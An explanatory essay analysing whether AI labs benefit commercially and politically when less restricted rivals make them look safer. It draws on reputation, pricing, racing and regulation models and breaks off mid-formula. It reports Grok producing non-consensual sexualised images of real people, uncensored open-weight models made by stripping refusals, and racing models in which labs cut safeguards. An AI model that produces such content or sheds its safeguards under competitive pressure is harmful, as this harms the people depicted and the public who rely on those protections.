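# Do AI labs benefit when unrestricted competitors make their models look safe?

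## What unrestricted AI products are and what a lab could gain from them

AI labs, the companies that train large AI models, use safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance of harm from their products. For example, they train chatbots to refuse some requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor for abuse. Labs differ a good deal in how strict they are, and some AI suppliers make little effort to limit harmful use. An unrestricted competitor is a supplier whose product has markedly weaker limits on harmful use than rival products of similar ability. Such a supplier might help more careful labs by making them look good in comparison, but it might also hurt them if customers and governments hold the whole industry responsible for what it does.

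Events in early 2026 suggested that an unrestricted product can make its competitors look safer but also bring regulation on them. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had been turning photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent, and Reuters reporters tested it with photographs of themselves. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January, including 31 in which the reporters had warned it that the person pictured was particularly vulnerable. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or near-identical requests every time, which gave anyone choosing between the four a reason to avoid Grok. In February, the UK Government's *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026) cited the action over Grok and promised to "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by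 illegal content duties". The planned duties would also apply to ChatGPT and Gemini, which had refused the reporters' requests and which City AM's *Starmer closes chatbot loophole in Online Safety Act* named alongside xAI.

### Three kinds of product

Some sellers build chatbots for criminals and offer them by subscription on underground forums and the messaging service Telegram, promising privacy and uncensored answers. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a report from the computer-security company Rapid7, describes an unstable trade in which some services are useful to fraudsters, others are public models repackaged at inflated prices, and many brands are short-lived.

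Academic researchers found even less substance to these tools. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 cybercrime forum threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed more than 3,000 by hand. They found many advertisements and requests for free access, but no significant evidence of users succeeding with the tools. Discussion of them had declined since early 2024. The researchers acknowledge that people who succeed may have little incentive to post about it, and a security company has some incentive to present the threat as active, so the truth could lie between the two accounts. Both report that criminals use mainstream AI products directly. Criminal chatbots are often much weaker than those products, and some are mainstream models under another name.

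A much larger supply comes from openly released models. Some labs publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. Labs usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, but other people can remove the refusals and publish the altered version. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, along with 8,164 repackaged copies, which remain available after the original disappears. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models on the same site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The two studies searched in different ways, so the difference between their totals does not show a trend.

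Not all of this activity is criminal. 10a Labs also found 1,643 published applications that use or recommend uncensored models. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, while the rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Many of the people who alter models are hobbyists, and 61% of them had published only one altered model. The company Venice.ai also sells access to uncensored models, in the same catalogue as mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

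Many of the altered models are hard to call competitors because they are built from AI labs' own models. More than half derive from models by Western companies, and where 10a Labs could identify the Western original, it was Meta's Llama in 52% of cases and Google's Gemma in 17%. If people come to fear uncensored models, Meta and Google may not look good by comparison, even though their own chatbots refused the Reuters requests.

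Some companies also promote their mainstream products as less restricted. Grok is the clearest example. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, writes that Musk pitches it as an edgier alternative to rivals with more safeguards, and that its image generator has a "spicy mode" for adult content. Hughes and colleagues distinguish tools that need specialist adaptation before they do harm from products that allow harmful uses "out of the box", and they put Grok's image generator in the second group.

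This difference probably affects the labs' prospects. A company choosing a chatbot for its staff might well compare Grok with ChatGPT, but it will not consider a subscription from a cybercrime forum and is unlikely to consider a hobbyist's altered copy of Llama. If careful labs gain customers because of unrestricted products, most should come from mainstream rivals. Criminal chatbots and altered models are more likely to affect labs indirectly, through news coverage and politics.

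### What a lab might gain

The most obvious gain is customers. A business that fears lawsuits or embarrassment may switch to a supplier with stronger safeguards, or pay more for one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that companies known for leadership on safety may earn a "trust premium" that helps them attract customers, partners and talented staff. A lab that leads a field of fairly careful firms would still earn some of this premium, so the question here is whether an unrestricted competitor increases it.

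A lab might also gain from regulation, in two ways that are easy to run together. Rules could be lighter, if lawmakers decide that careful labs need little supervision. Or they could be better aimed, so that most of the cost falls on suppliers who behave badly. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 shows how much depends on the aim. As Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains, the Act makes it a crime to make or supply "nudification tools", meaning software that produces fake nude images of people. A lab that never offered such a tool loses nothing by this, and may even welcome it. But the Act also empowers ministers to extend the Online Safety Act, under which a company can face a penalty of up to 10% of its global revenue, to any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content. That power covers careful and careless firms alike. (It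 is a power to extend the law, and does not itself extend it.)

The remaining gain is that people may more readily believe a lab when it says its model is safe. Few outsiders can check that claim, because most safeguards are invisible to them and testing takes expertise. A bad competitor makes some of the difference visible, since anyone can understand that one chatbot produced a humiliating picture and three others declined. This trust may help the lab later. Williams and colleagues note that a strong safety record can protect a company's reputation when something goes wrong with its own product.

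A lab could get some of these benefits without the others. It could win customers while a parliament imposes new duties on it, or persuade the public that it is the responsible lab without selling more subscriptions.

### Contrast and contagion

Two opposing effects lie behind these possibilities. Contrast means that one firm's bad conduct makes another look better. Contagion, which some researchers call spillover, means that one firm's bad conduct lowers trust in other firms of the same kind. Research on business scandals has studied both. *When an Industry Peer Is Accused of Financial Misconduct* (Naumovska and Lavie, 2021) compares a "stigma effect" on firms that have not been accused with a "competition effect" that can benefit them.

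Contagion harms some bystanders more than others. *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct* (Paruchuri and Misangyi, 2015) explains this by dividing contagion into two steps. Investors first generalise one firm's guilt to its industry, then judge how far each of the other firms shares in it. Similarly, someone who reads about Grok's images might conclude that chatbots are dangerous, and might or might not then decide that ChatGPT is dangerous in the same way. A lab that wants to look safer by contrast has to interrupt this reasoning at one of these steps.

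Contrast and contagion can happen at once. Suppose 100 businesses buy AI, 60 from a careful lab and 40 from an unrestricted rival. After a scandal at the rival, five of its customers switch to the careful lab (contrast). Another 15 of the rival's customers stop using AI altogether, as do ten of the careful lab's (contagion). The careful lab now has 55 of the remaining 75 customers. Its market share has risen from 60% to 73%, even though it has lost five customers overall.

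A lab's sales equal its share multiplied by the size of the market, so it gains only if its share grows by a larger factor than the market shrinks. In the example, the share grows by a factor of 1.22 while the market shrinks by a factor of 1.33. If eleven or more of the rival's customers had switched, with everything else the same, the lab would have gained.

A lab's rising market share is therefore weak evidence that a rival's misconduct has helped it, and an industry average can also mislead. *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) found that when a firm announced bankruptcy, the combined share value of its competitors fell by 1% on average. That figure is net of any gains to competitors. Bankruptcy differs from misconduct, but in both cases a net figure can hide gains that are offset by losses.

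### Safe, and safer than someone else

Comparing two products can show that one is safer than the other, but not that either is safe. For example, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, from IBTimes UK, describes later tests by the magazine WIRED. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked the testers' requests. Gemini did better than Grok and rejected one request, but it still ended up generating an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

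Specialists in AI risk call this the difference between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total chance and size of harm from a model. Marginal risk is the harm the model adds compared with a baseline, which is a state of the world that the assessor chooses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fraudsters use a lab's model to commit 100 frauds in a year. Those 100 frauds are the absolute risk. If the fraudsters would have committed 60 of them without any AI, the marginal risk against that baseline is 40. If the baseline includes an unrestricted competitor's model, and they could have committed 95 of the frauds with it, the marginal risk is only 5. The marginal risk falls even though the lab's model is unchanged and fraudsters still use it to commit 100 frauds.

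Williams and colleagues call measuring marginal risk a sensible approach in general, partly because absolute risk is so hard to estimate for rare catastrophes, but they are concerned about the choice of baseline. An assessor can compare a model with unaided people, with the models available in some earlier year, with the lab's previous model, or with a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues consider the competitor's model an unusual choice, and find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more people.

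The choice matters in practice because of safety frameworks, the policies in which labs state what safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and some let labs count competitors' models in the baseline. An unrestricted competitor may therefore make a lab's product look safer in the lab's own risk assessment, even if no customer or minister has noticed the difference.

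### What would count as evidence

A lab benefits from an unrestricted competitor if its sales, the rules it faces or people's trust in it are better than they would have been without that competitor. No one can observe what would have happened without it. In a growing market, a careful lab's sales may rise after a rival's scandal, but they might have risen just as much without the scandal because of a better model or a lower price. The same problem applies to legislation. The gap in British law that ministers set out to close existed before the Grok scandal, and they might have closed it anyway, perhaps later or with a milder law.

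Researchers who study other industries often deal with this by measuring whether a scandal changes the gap between firms that are more exposed to it and firms that are less exposed, a method called difference-in-differences. *The spillover effects of financial misconduct on the value of cash* applies it to firms that nobody has accused, comparing those at higher and lower risk of being caught up in litigation, and finds support for both harmful and helpful effects. The method works poorly for AI because there are only a few large labs, they sell similar products, and their customers read the same news, so it is hard to find a group that a scandal has not affected. Altered open models are also always available, so if their effect is steady, there is no "before" and "after" to compare.

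The available evidence comes from formal models, experiments on people, scandals in other industries, AI incidents, surveys and sales data, and the labs' own written policies. Researchers can use formal models and experiments to compare outcomes with and without the bad competitor, but only in a simplified market or with volunteers. The other four kinds of evidence concern real firms, but the competitor was always present, so they don't include a comparison without it.

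## What models of reputation, pricing and racing predict

In formal models, a careless firm's effect on a careful rival depends largely on what they compete for. In models of reputation, a careless firm usually lowers trust in the others. In models of pricing where buyers can see how safe each product is, a careless firm raises the careful firm's profit. Racing models focus more on the careful firm's safeguards than on its profit, and they predict that it will cut those safeguards to keep up.

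### Shared reputations

Collective reputation is what the public believes about a group as a whole. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models it to explain why corruption persists in some societies and how firms sustain a name for quality. The model assumes that outsiders see each member's past conduct imperfectly, so they judge a member partly by its own record and partly by how the rest of the group has behaved. The group's reputation would not matter if outsiders saw all of that conduct, because they would judge each member separately, and members would have no reason to behave well if outsiders saw none of it.

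In the version Tirole circulated in 1993, a buyer meets a new supplier in each period and decides whether to trust it with an important task or only a minor one. Some suppliers never cheat and some always do. The rest are opportunists, who cheat if the immediate gain exceeds what they would lose in future business. The buyer only sometimes finds out that a supplier has cheated before, so a clean record is imperfect evidence of honesty.

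The group can then settle into either of two stable patterns. If most suppliers are honest, buyers trust anyone with a clean record, so a clean record is worth keeping. If most suppliers cheat, buyers distrust even those with clean records, so opportunists have little to gain from honesty and cheat, which justifies the distrust. Tirole shows that a brief spell of extra temptation can move a group permanently from the honest pattern to the cheating one. Suppliers who cheated during that spell have damaged their records and keep cheating. Buyers cannot tell newcomers apart from these suppliers and distrust them too, so the newcomers also have little to gain from honesty and cheat. A brief crackdown does not undo the damage, because trust returns only after several periods without cheating.

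If the suppliers are AI labs, an unrestricted competitor lowers trust in every lab whose conduct is hard to check. It also gives those labs less reason to be careful, since customers would not believe that they were. A careless competitor could therefore lower the others' standards without taking any of their customers.

Tirole's model fits AI labs only loosely, though. It describes large groups whose members come and go, so that no member's conduct noticeably changes the group's reputation. There are only a few large AI labs, and they are well known, so customers can keep track of which one produced a scandal. Each lab also has a large stake in what people think of AI. The model probably fits safeguards that outsiders can't inspect, such as protection against theft of an AI model, better than limits on what a chatbot will draw.

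### When an accident is news about the technology

An accident at one AI lab could harm even a competitor whose carefulness nobody doubted, because it can change what people believe about the technology that all the labs share. In Tirole's model, however, a bad competitor would not harm such a lab. A small example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of shared technology.

Suppose buyers think there is a 0.5 probability that AI is controllable. If it is, a careful lab causes serious harm with probability 0.1 and a careless one with probability 0.6. If it is not, precautions are useless and either kind of lab causes serious harm with probability 0.7. Buyers know that lab A is careful and give lab B a 0.5 probability of being careful.

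Before anything happens, the expected harm from A (the probability that it causes harm) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.40. For B, it is 0.35 if AI is controllable (halfway between 0.1 and 0.6) and 0.7 if it is not, which averages to 0.525.

Then B causes harm. That was twice as likely if AI is uncontrollable (0.7 against 0.35), so by Bayes' rule the probability that AI is controllable falls from a half to a third. The expected harm from A rises to 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.50. The expected harm from B rises more, to 0.643, because buyers also now think B is less likely to be careful (0.38 instead of 0.5). The same event therefore widens A's lead over B from 0.125 to 0.143 (contrast) and lowers trust in A (contagion), even though buyers reason correctly.

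The effect on A's sales depends on how much risk each buyer will accept. A buyer who tolerates an expected harm of up to 0.45 would have bought from A before the accident and now buys from nobody. One who tolerates up to 0.6 could have used B before and now has to choose A or go without. So A gains among the less cautious buyers and loses some of the most cautious, who are the natural customers of a careful lab.

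The size of the effect depends on what buyers already thought of B.

| What buyers believed about B | Expected harm from A | Expected harm from B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly careless | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.65 → 0.654 | 0.25 → 0.23 |
| Careful with probability 0.5 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.525 → 0.643 | 0.125 → 0.143 |
| Certainly careful | 0.40 → 0.625 | 0.40 → 0.625 | 0 → 0 |

If buyers were certain that B was careless, they learn little about AI from the harm, because it was likely whether or not AI is controllable. If they were certain that B was careful, harm was seven times as likely with uncontrollable AI as with controllable AI, so they conclude that precautions probably don't work. An accident at another careful lab is therefore a much greater threat to a careful lab than an accident at a notoriously careless competitor.

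But an accident at a notorious competitor, B, does not improve A's relative position either. It slightly shrinks A's lead, because buyers learn nothing new about B, and the little they learn about AI in general makes A's precautions count for less. Any advantage A gets from the contrast with an openly unrestricted competitor should already exist before the scandal.

If B, whose reputation is uncertain, causes no harm, the expected harm from A falls to 0.29. The average over both outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still exactly 0.40. B's existence therefore doesn't reduce trust in A on average, even though its accidents do, as long as buyers judge B correctly and give uneventful periods their due weight. People who learn about AI mainly from news of scandals may not do that. The experiments on contagion address whether they update in anything like this way.

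### Selling safety to buyers who can see it

The standard model of quality competition comes from Avner Shaked and John Sutton's *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982). Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) uses a model of this kind to study regulation. Here quality means safety. Two firms offer products with safety levels h and l, where h is higher, and then set prices. Buyers' taste for safety, t, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each buyer values a product at t times its safety level, minus the price. A buyer chooses the product they value more, or neither if both values are below zero. The simplest case, where production costs nothing, comes first.

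A buyer prefers the safer product if t(h − l) exceeds the difference in price. When each firm sets its best price given the other's, the safer firm charges 2h(h − l)/(4h − l) and sells to a fraction 2h/(4h − l) of all buyers. Its profit is the product of the two:

4h²(h − l)/(4h − l)²

Let h be 1. If the rival's safety is 0.5, the safer firm charges 0.286, sells to 57% of buyers and earns 0.163. If the rival's safety is only 0.2, the safer firm charges 0.421, sells to 53% and earns 0.222, which is 36% more. The rival is now a worse substitute, so the safer firm can raise its price without losing many customers. This is a pure contrast effect, and the gain comes entirely from the higher price. Market share would not reveal it, because the safer firm makes two thirds of all sales in both cases.

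Without the rival, the safer firm would charge 0.5, sell to half of all buyers and earn 0.25. So a careful lab does better against an unrestricted competitor than against a moderately careful one, but does best with no competitor. Whether labs benefit from a product like Grok depends on whether the comparison is with a more restricted Grok or with no Grok.

If achieving safety level h costs h²/2, the model also predicts that the safer firm will lower its own standards only slightly when its rival becomes less safe. Its best safety level is about 0.265 against a rival at 0.1 and 0.25 against a rival with no safety at all, a drop of about 6%.

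Ronnen explains why the safer firm's safety level changes at all, starting with the opposite case, a legal minimum standard. The minimum forces the less safe firm to improve, which makes the two products more alike and intensifies price competition. The safer firm, which already met the standard, then raises its own safety to regain some of the gap. A fall in the rival's safety has the reverse effect, because the gap widens without any effort by the safer firm. If both firms bear a cost of h²/2 for safety level h and no law applies, they settle at safety levels of about 0.253 and 0.048. A minimum of 0.09 would raise the safer firm's level to about 0.262 but cut its profit from 0.024 to 0.017. A lab may therefore have a commercial reason to oppose a rule it already obeys, a possibility that models of lobbying and lawmaking develop further.

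Ronnen found that such a minimum quality standard makes all consumers better off when firms compete by setting prices. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, showed that even a mild standard lowers total welfare when firms choose quantities instead. AI labs set prices, but they must also build computing capacity in advance, which limits how much they can sell, so either model could fit them better.

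### When buyers cannot see safety, or someone else is harmed

All of this assumes that buyers know h and l. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes what happens when they don't. Buyers of used cars cannot tell good ones from bad ones ("lemons"), so they offer a price that reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average quality and pushes the price down further.

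The benefit of contrast similarly disappears in the pricing model if buyers can't tell how safe each product is. With safety levels of 1 and 0.2, buyers treat both products as having a safety of 0.6. Since the products now seem identical, the two firms undercut each other until the price just covers the cost of production. The safer firm's profit falls from 0.222 to zero, and it makes a loss if its safety cost anything to develop. A less safe rival now hurts the safer firm by lowering what buyers expect from both, instead of helping it by contrast.

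A firm that earns a premium on each sale has some reason not to secretly cut quality, because it will lose repeat business once customers find out. But Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, showed that firms competing for market share can bid the premium away, which removes that reason. Kranton suggests that industry associations that set standards and punish members may therefore be necessary.

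Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers a lemons problem in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. They did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each round could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Participants who knew nothing about the individual systems used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid the bad ones, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Even participants with full information delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Limited disclosure can therefore restore a good deal of the contrast between good and bad systems. But accuracy is easy to put on a label, and the participants in this experiment bore the losses from wrong answers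 themselves.

AI products often harm people other than the buyer. Someone who asks Grok for a sexualised image of a stranger is not harmed by getting it, and may well see a refusal as a defect. If buyers care about only a tenth of the harm a product does, they will pay only a tenth as much for safety. In the version of the model with costs, a lab's best safety level against a rival with none falls from 0.25 to 0.025. The lab's gain from looking safer than its rival shrinks in proportion, so in this model labs have the least reason for restraint when the victims are strangers.

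Businesses are better customers in this respect because they bear some of the cost of an accident. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a lab that sells access to competing firms, such as travel agencies with an AI chatbot. The lab invests in safety and bargains with the firms over fees, and then the firms make further safety investments and compete for customers. The firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, since each wants an advantage over the others. The lab may spend too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value its investment creates. Tsoy considers everyday errors such as bad legal advice, not catastrophes.

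### Racing to be first

Neither reputation nor price matters much if the first firm to build a powerful technology takes most of the reward. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this situation. Each of several teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is called "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

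Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, where e is enmity, so its expected gain is seε/μ. But if it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if this is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity is 0.5 instead, two teams choose complete safety.

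The teams in this formula are alike, so it does not isolate the effect of a careless one. If two labs know each other's capabilities and A leads B by 0.2, A wins as long as its safety level exceeds B's by less than 0.2. When B chooses 0.6, A can choose almost 0.8. If B drops to 0.1, A has to drop below 0.3 or lose, though it could still correctly say that its AI is safer than B's. Each cut by B forces an equal cut by A, whereas in the pricing model a fall of 0.1 in the rival's safety lowered the safer firm's by only about 0.015. The models differ because a firm that sells safety keeps its customers when a rival gets worse, while a racer that keeps its standards may lose the whole prize.

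A can choose a higher safety level if its rival, B, fears disaster. B will then undercut A on safety only while the chance of winning is worth the added risk. Armstrong and colleagues show that this lets the leader, A, choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4. If B were indifferent to disaster and took no precautions, A could go no higher than 0.2.

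Only some unrestricted competitors can have this effect. In the racing model, A can be completely safe and still win if its lead is more than 1. Criminal chatbots and altered copies of older open models are well behind the best systems, so they put no pressure on the leading labs, but a mainstream rival with a comparable AI model does. The effect also depends on the type of safeguard. Months of testing before a release delay a lab, but a filter that blocks nude images of real people barely slows it down, so a lab in the racing model has no reason to drop the filter.

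### Does anyone slow down?

Several models from 2025 and 2026 bear on whether labs can escape this result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. The more firms there are, the larger the share of the industry's resources that goes into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. But if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

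Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about restraint by a single lab. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule, this would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%. If only one lab follows the rule, its rivals also slow down, but by less than the one-for-one matching in the example above.

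Gan also separates two reasons for racing: each lab wants to beat the others to the prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Removing only the contest for the prize closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. These figures depend partly on Gan's method, which assumes how fast the labs race and then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that speed. The contest therefore accounts for any speed that the other forces in the model don't explain.

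The models disagree most sharply about whether fear of catastrophe restrains competitors. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe would be. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a high enough risk rules out endless racing. That paper models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race when the risk is low, either racing or restraint can last when it is intermediate, and both hold back when it is high.

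The difference between the two results comes from whether a firm can lower its own chance of disaster by waiting, which it can if its rival will wait too. The restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on each firm knowing that the other also wants to survive, so a rival that did not care about surviving would remove it. Restraint is also weaker if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can then build a larger lead before the other reacts. Armstrong and colleagues had found almost the opposite, that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) shows that information can raise or lower risk, since rivals who discover that they are far apart in capability compete less.

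A careless competitor might even help a lab by showing it what is safe to release. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms choose between releasing a product now and testing it first. If their products carry similar risks, one firm's early release shows the other whether its own product is safe, so a firm may prefer to wait and let its rival take the risk. But similarity also makes a premature rush to market more likely, because releasing early benefits a firm most when both products turn out to be safe, and similar products are more likely to be safe together.

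*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but buyers may discover that a team has skipped its precautions and abandon its product. Suppose that skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, which raises its share against one careful rival from 50% to 60%. If we ignore the cost of precautions and the final prize, a one-in-six chance of discovery is enough to cancel the gain. The contrast between careful and careless teams can therefore slow a race if buyers find out which teams skipped precautions.

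Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers play a race in which an unsafe move advanced them 1.5 steps instead of one but raised their own risk of a setback. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. This tentatively supports the idea that carelessness spreads between racers. However, the researchers found the pattern in exploratory analysis, after the data had supported neither of their planned hypotheses, and the volunteers risked only their own winnings.

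### Sharing or hoarding safety research

The models make different predictions about whether a lab will share a discovery that makes AI safer. The lab should share it with competitors if contagion dominates, because their accidents damage the lab too, but keep it to itself if contrast dominates. In the pricing example, helping the rival improve from 0.2 to 0.5 would cost the safer firm 26% of its profit.

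In the updating example, sharing that makes B careful helps A only if buyers don't know about it. If they know, each accident at B does more damage to trust in A, which on average cancels A's gain from B having fewer accidents. If buyers still think B has only a 0.5 chance of being careful, the probability that B causes harm falls from 0.525 to 0.40, and the expected harm that buyers attribute to A falls on average from 0.40 to 0.374. So a lab that fears contagion does best by helping its rivals quietly, though it also gains from open help if accidents attract more attention than periods without accidents.

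In models of racing, labs have reasons both to share safety research and to withhold it. When a rival takes more precautions, a lab can take more itself with less risk of falling behind, which favours sharing. But some safety research also makes AI models more useful, so publishing it would shorten the lab's lead. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability discoveries at once, the race would slow to the pace set by the common rule because no lab could get ahead, but no lab has a reason to start publishing alone.

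Contagion may be stronger for safety than for ordinary performance, because safety is harder for customers to compare. If ChatGPT fails at a task, a customer can try Claude and see within a minute whether it does better. Serious harmful behaviour is rare, so Anthropic would find it hard to prove that Claude is less prone to it, and the customer may become wary of AI in general. Labs would then be willing to share safety research but likely to spend too little on it, since much of the benefit would go to their competitors. The argument is weaker for refusals, which anyone can compare, as the Reuters reporters did with Grok and its rivals.

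Labs' actual behaviour is hard to interpret. The blog post *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that they may be "safety hoarding", partly to be known as "the only safe lab" and partly to be ready before competitors if regulation tightens. Its evidence is mostly anecdotal. A former OpenAI employee wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, and the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Anthropic researchers said they were generally free to publish, though their teams weigh the effort involved. The post also cites interviews in the self-driving car industry, where staff regarded safety data as a competitive asset.

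In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement is consistent with contagion, but a lab gives away less by warning a rival about a danger than by sharing the remedy.

Labs may also withhold findings because publishing takes time and some findings would help attackers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that labs may avoid working together on safety because they fear antitrust action, even when the collaboration would clearly do good. Counting published papers therefore cannot settle whether contrast or contagion is stronger. The safeguards that labs give away would be better evidence, since a lab that profits from contrast should keep to itself the ones its customers notice and pay for.

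## What models of regulation predict

When one AI company causes a scandal, lawmakers become more likely to regulate all AI companies. Whether this helps or hurts a careful lab depends mainly on what the new rule covers.

### Broad and narrow rules

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scandal at an unrestricted competitor raises the chance of a new rule from 20% to 50%. A broad rule would require every AI company to commission audits and file reports, which would cost the careful lab 100. The scandal makes that cost 30 percentage points more likely, so it raises the lab's expected loss by 30. A narrow rule would ban one practice that the lab already avoids almost entirely. Complying would cost the lab 10, but it would gain 30 in sales taken from the rival, for a net gain of 20. In that case, the scandal is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6 to the lab.

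Whether the lab gains or loses therefore depends on how broad the rule is. With these numbers, the scandal helps the lab only if there is less than a one in six chance that a new rule would be broad.

A scandal may also change which rule lawmakers consider. If they had a 20% chance of passing the broad rule, but after the scandal pursued the narrow one instead, with a 50% chance of passing it, the lab's expected outcome would improve from a loss of 20 to a gain of 10. A competitor could therefore help a careful lab by giving lawmakers something specific to ban.

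The lab also has more reason to lobby over the details of a rule after a scandal. It is 120 better off under the narrow rule than the broad one, so securing the narrow version is worth 24 on average when the chance of any rule is 20%, and 60 when it is 50%.

### Acting first to avoid a law

A lab might prefer to have no new rule. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that cut pollution voluntarily to prevent a law. The firms first decide how much to cut. Consumers then decide whether to organise politically, which is costly, and if they do, the two sides lobby over how strict the law should be. The firms can avoid this by cutting pollution enough that consumers would gain less from a law than they would spend fighting for it.

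For example, suppose careful labs' products do 60 units of harm to the public, a law would eliminate that harm, and a campaign for the law would cost 40 units. People will campaign because the harm exceeds the cost. But if the labs voluntarily remove just over 20 units of harm, less than 40 remain, and the campaign is no longer worth its cost. The labs then avoid the law by doing about a third of what it would have required.

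An unrestricted competitor makes it harder for careful labs to prevent regulation by reducing harm voluntarily. If it adds another 30 units of harm and refuses to cut any, the careful labs must remove just over 50 to keep the public from campaigning. A scandal also lowers the cost of campaigning, because news coverage recruits supporters. If that cost falls from 40 to 25, the careful labs would have to remove more than 65, but they only cause 60. They then can't prevent an industry-wide law, however careful they are, so they have less reason to try.

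The result depends on how hard it is to organise, and on whether the firms willing to restrain themselves cause enough of the harm. Maxwell and colleagues also found some evidence that a greater threat of legislation led firms to release less toxic waste. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups. Their evidence doesn't show that the cuts prevented any laws. If AI labs behave similarly, they should add voluntary safeguards when a rival's scandal makes regulation more likely, and relax them when lawmakers lose interest.

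A firm may voluntarily cut pollution either to deter campaigns for tighter standards or to encourage tighter standards that raise its rivals' costs (Innes and Sam, 2008). A lab's voluntary safeguards therefore do not show whether it wants a law.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm may support a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors. The dominant firm raises the small firms' production costs, for example by securing a new product standard. The small firms then sell less, and the dominant firm can raise its price or take their customers. It gains if the price it can charge for the same output rises by more than its own average cost.

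The price rises by only part of the fringe's extra cost:

price rise = extra cost to the fringe of each unit × 1/(1 + ε/((1 − σ)η))

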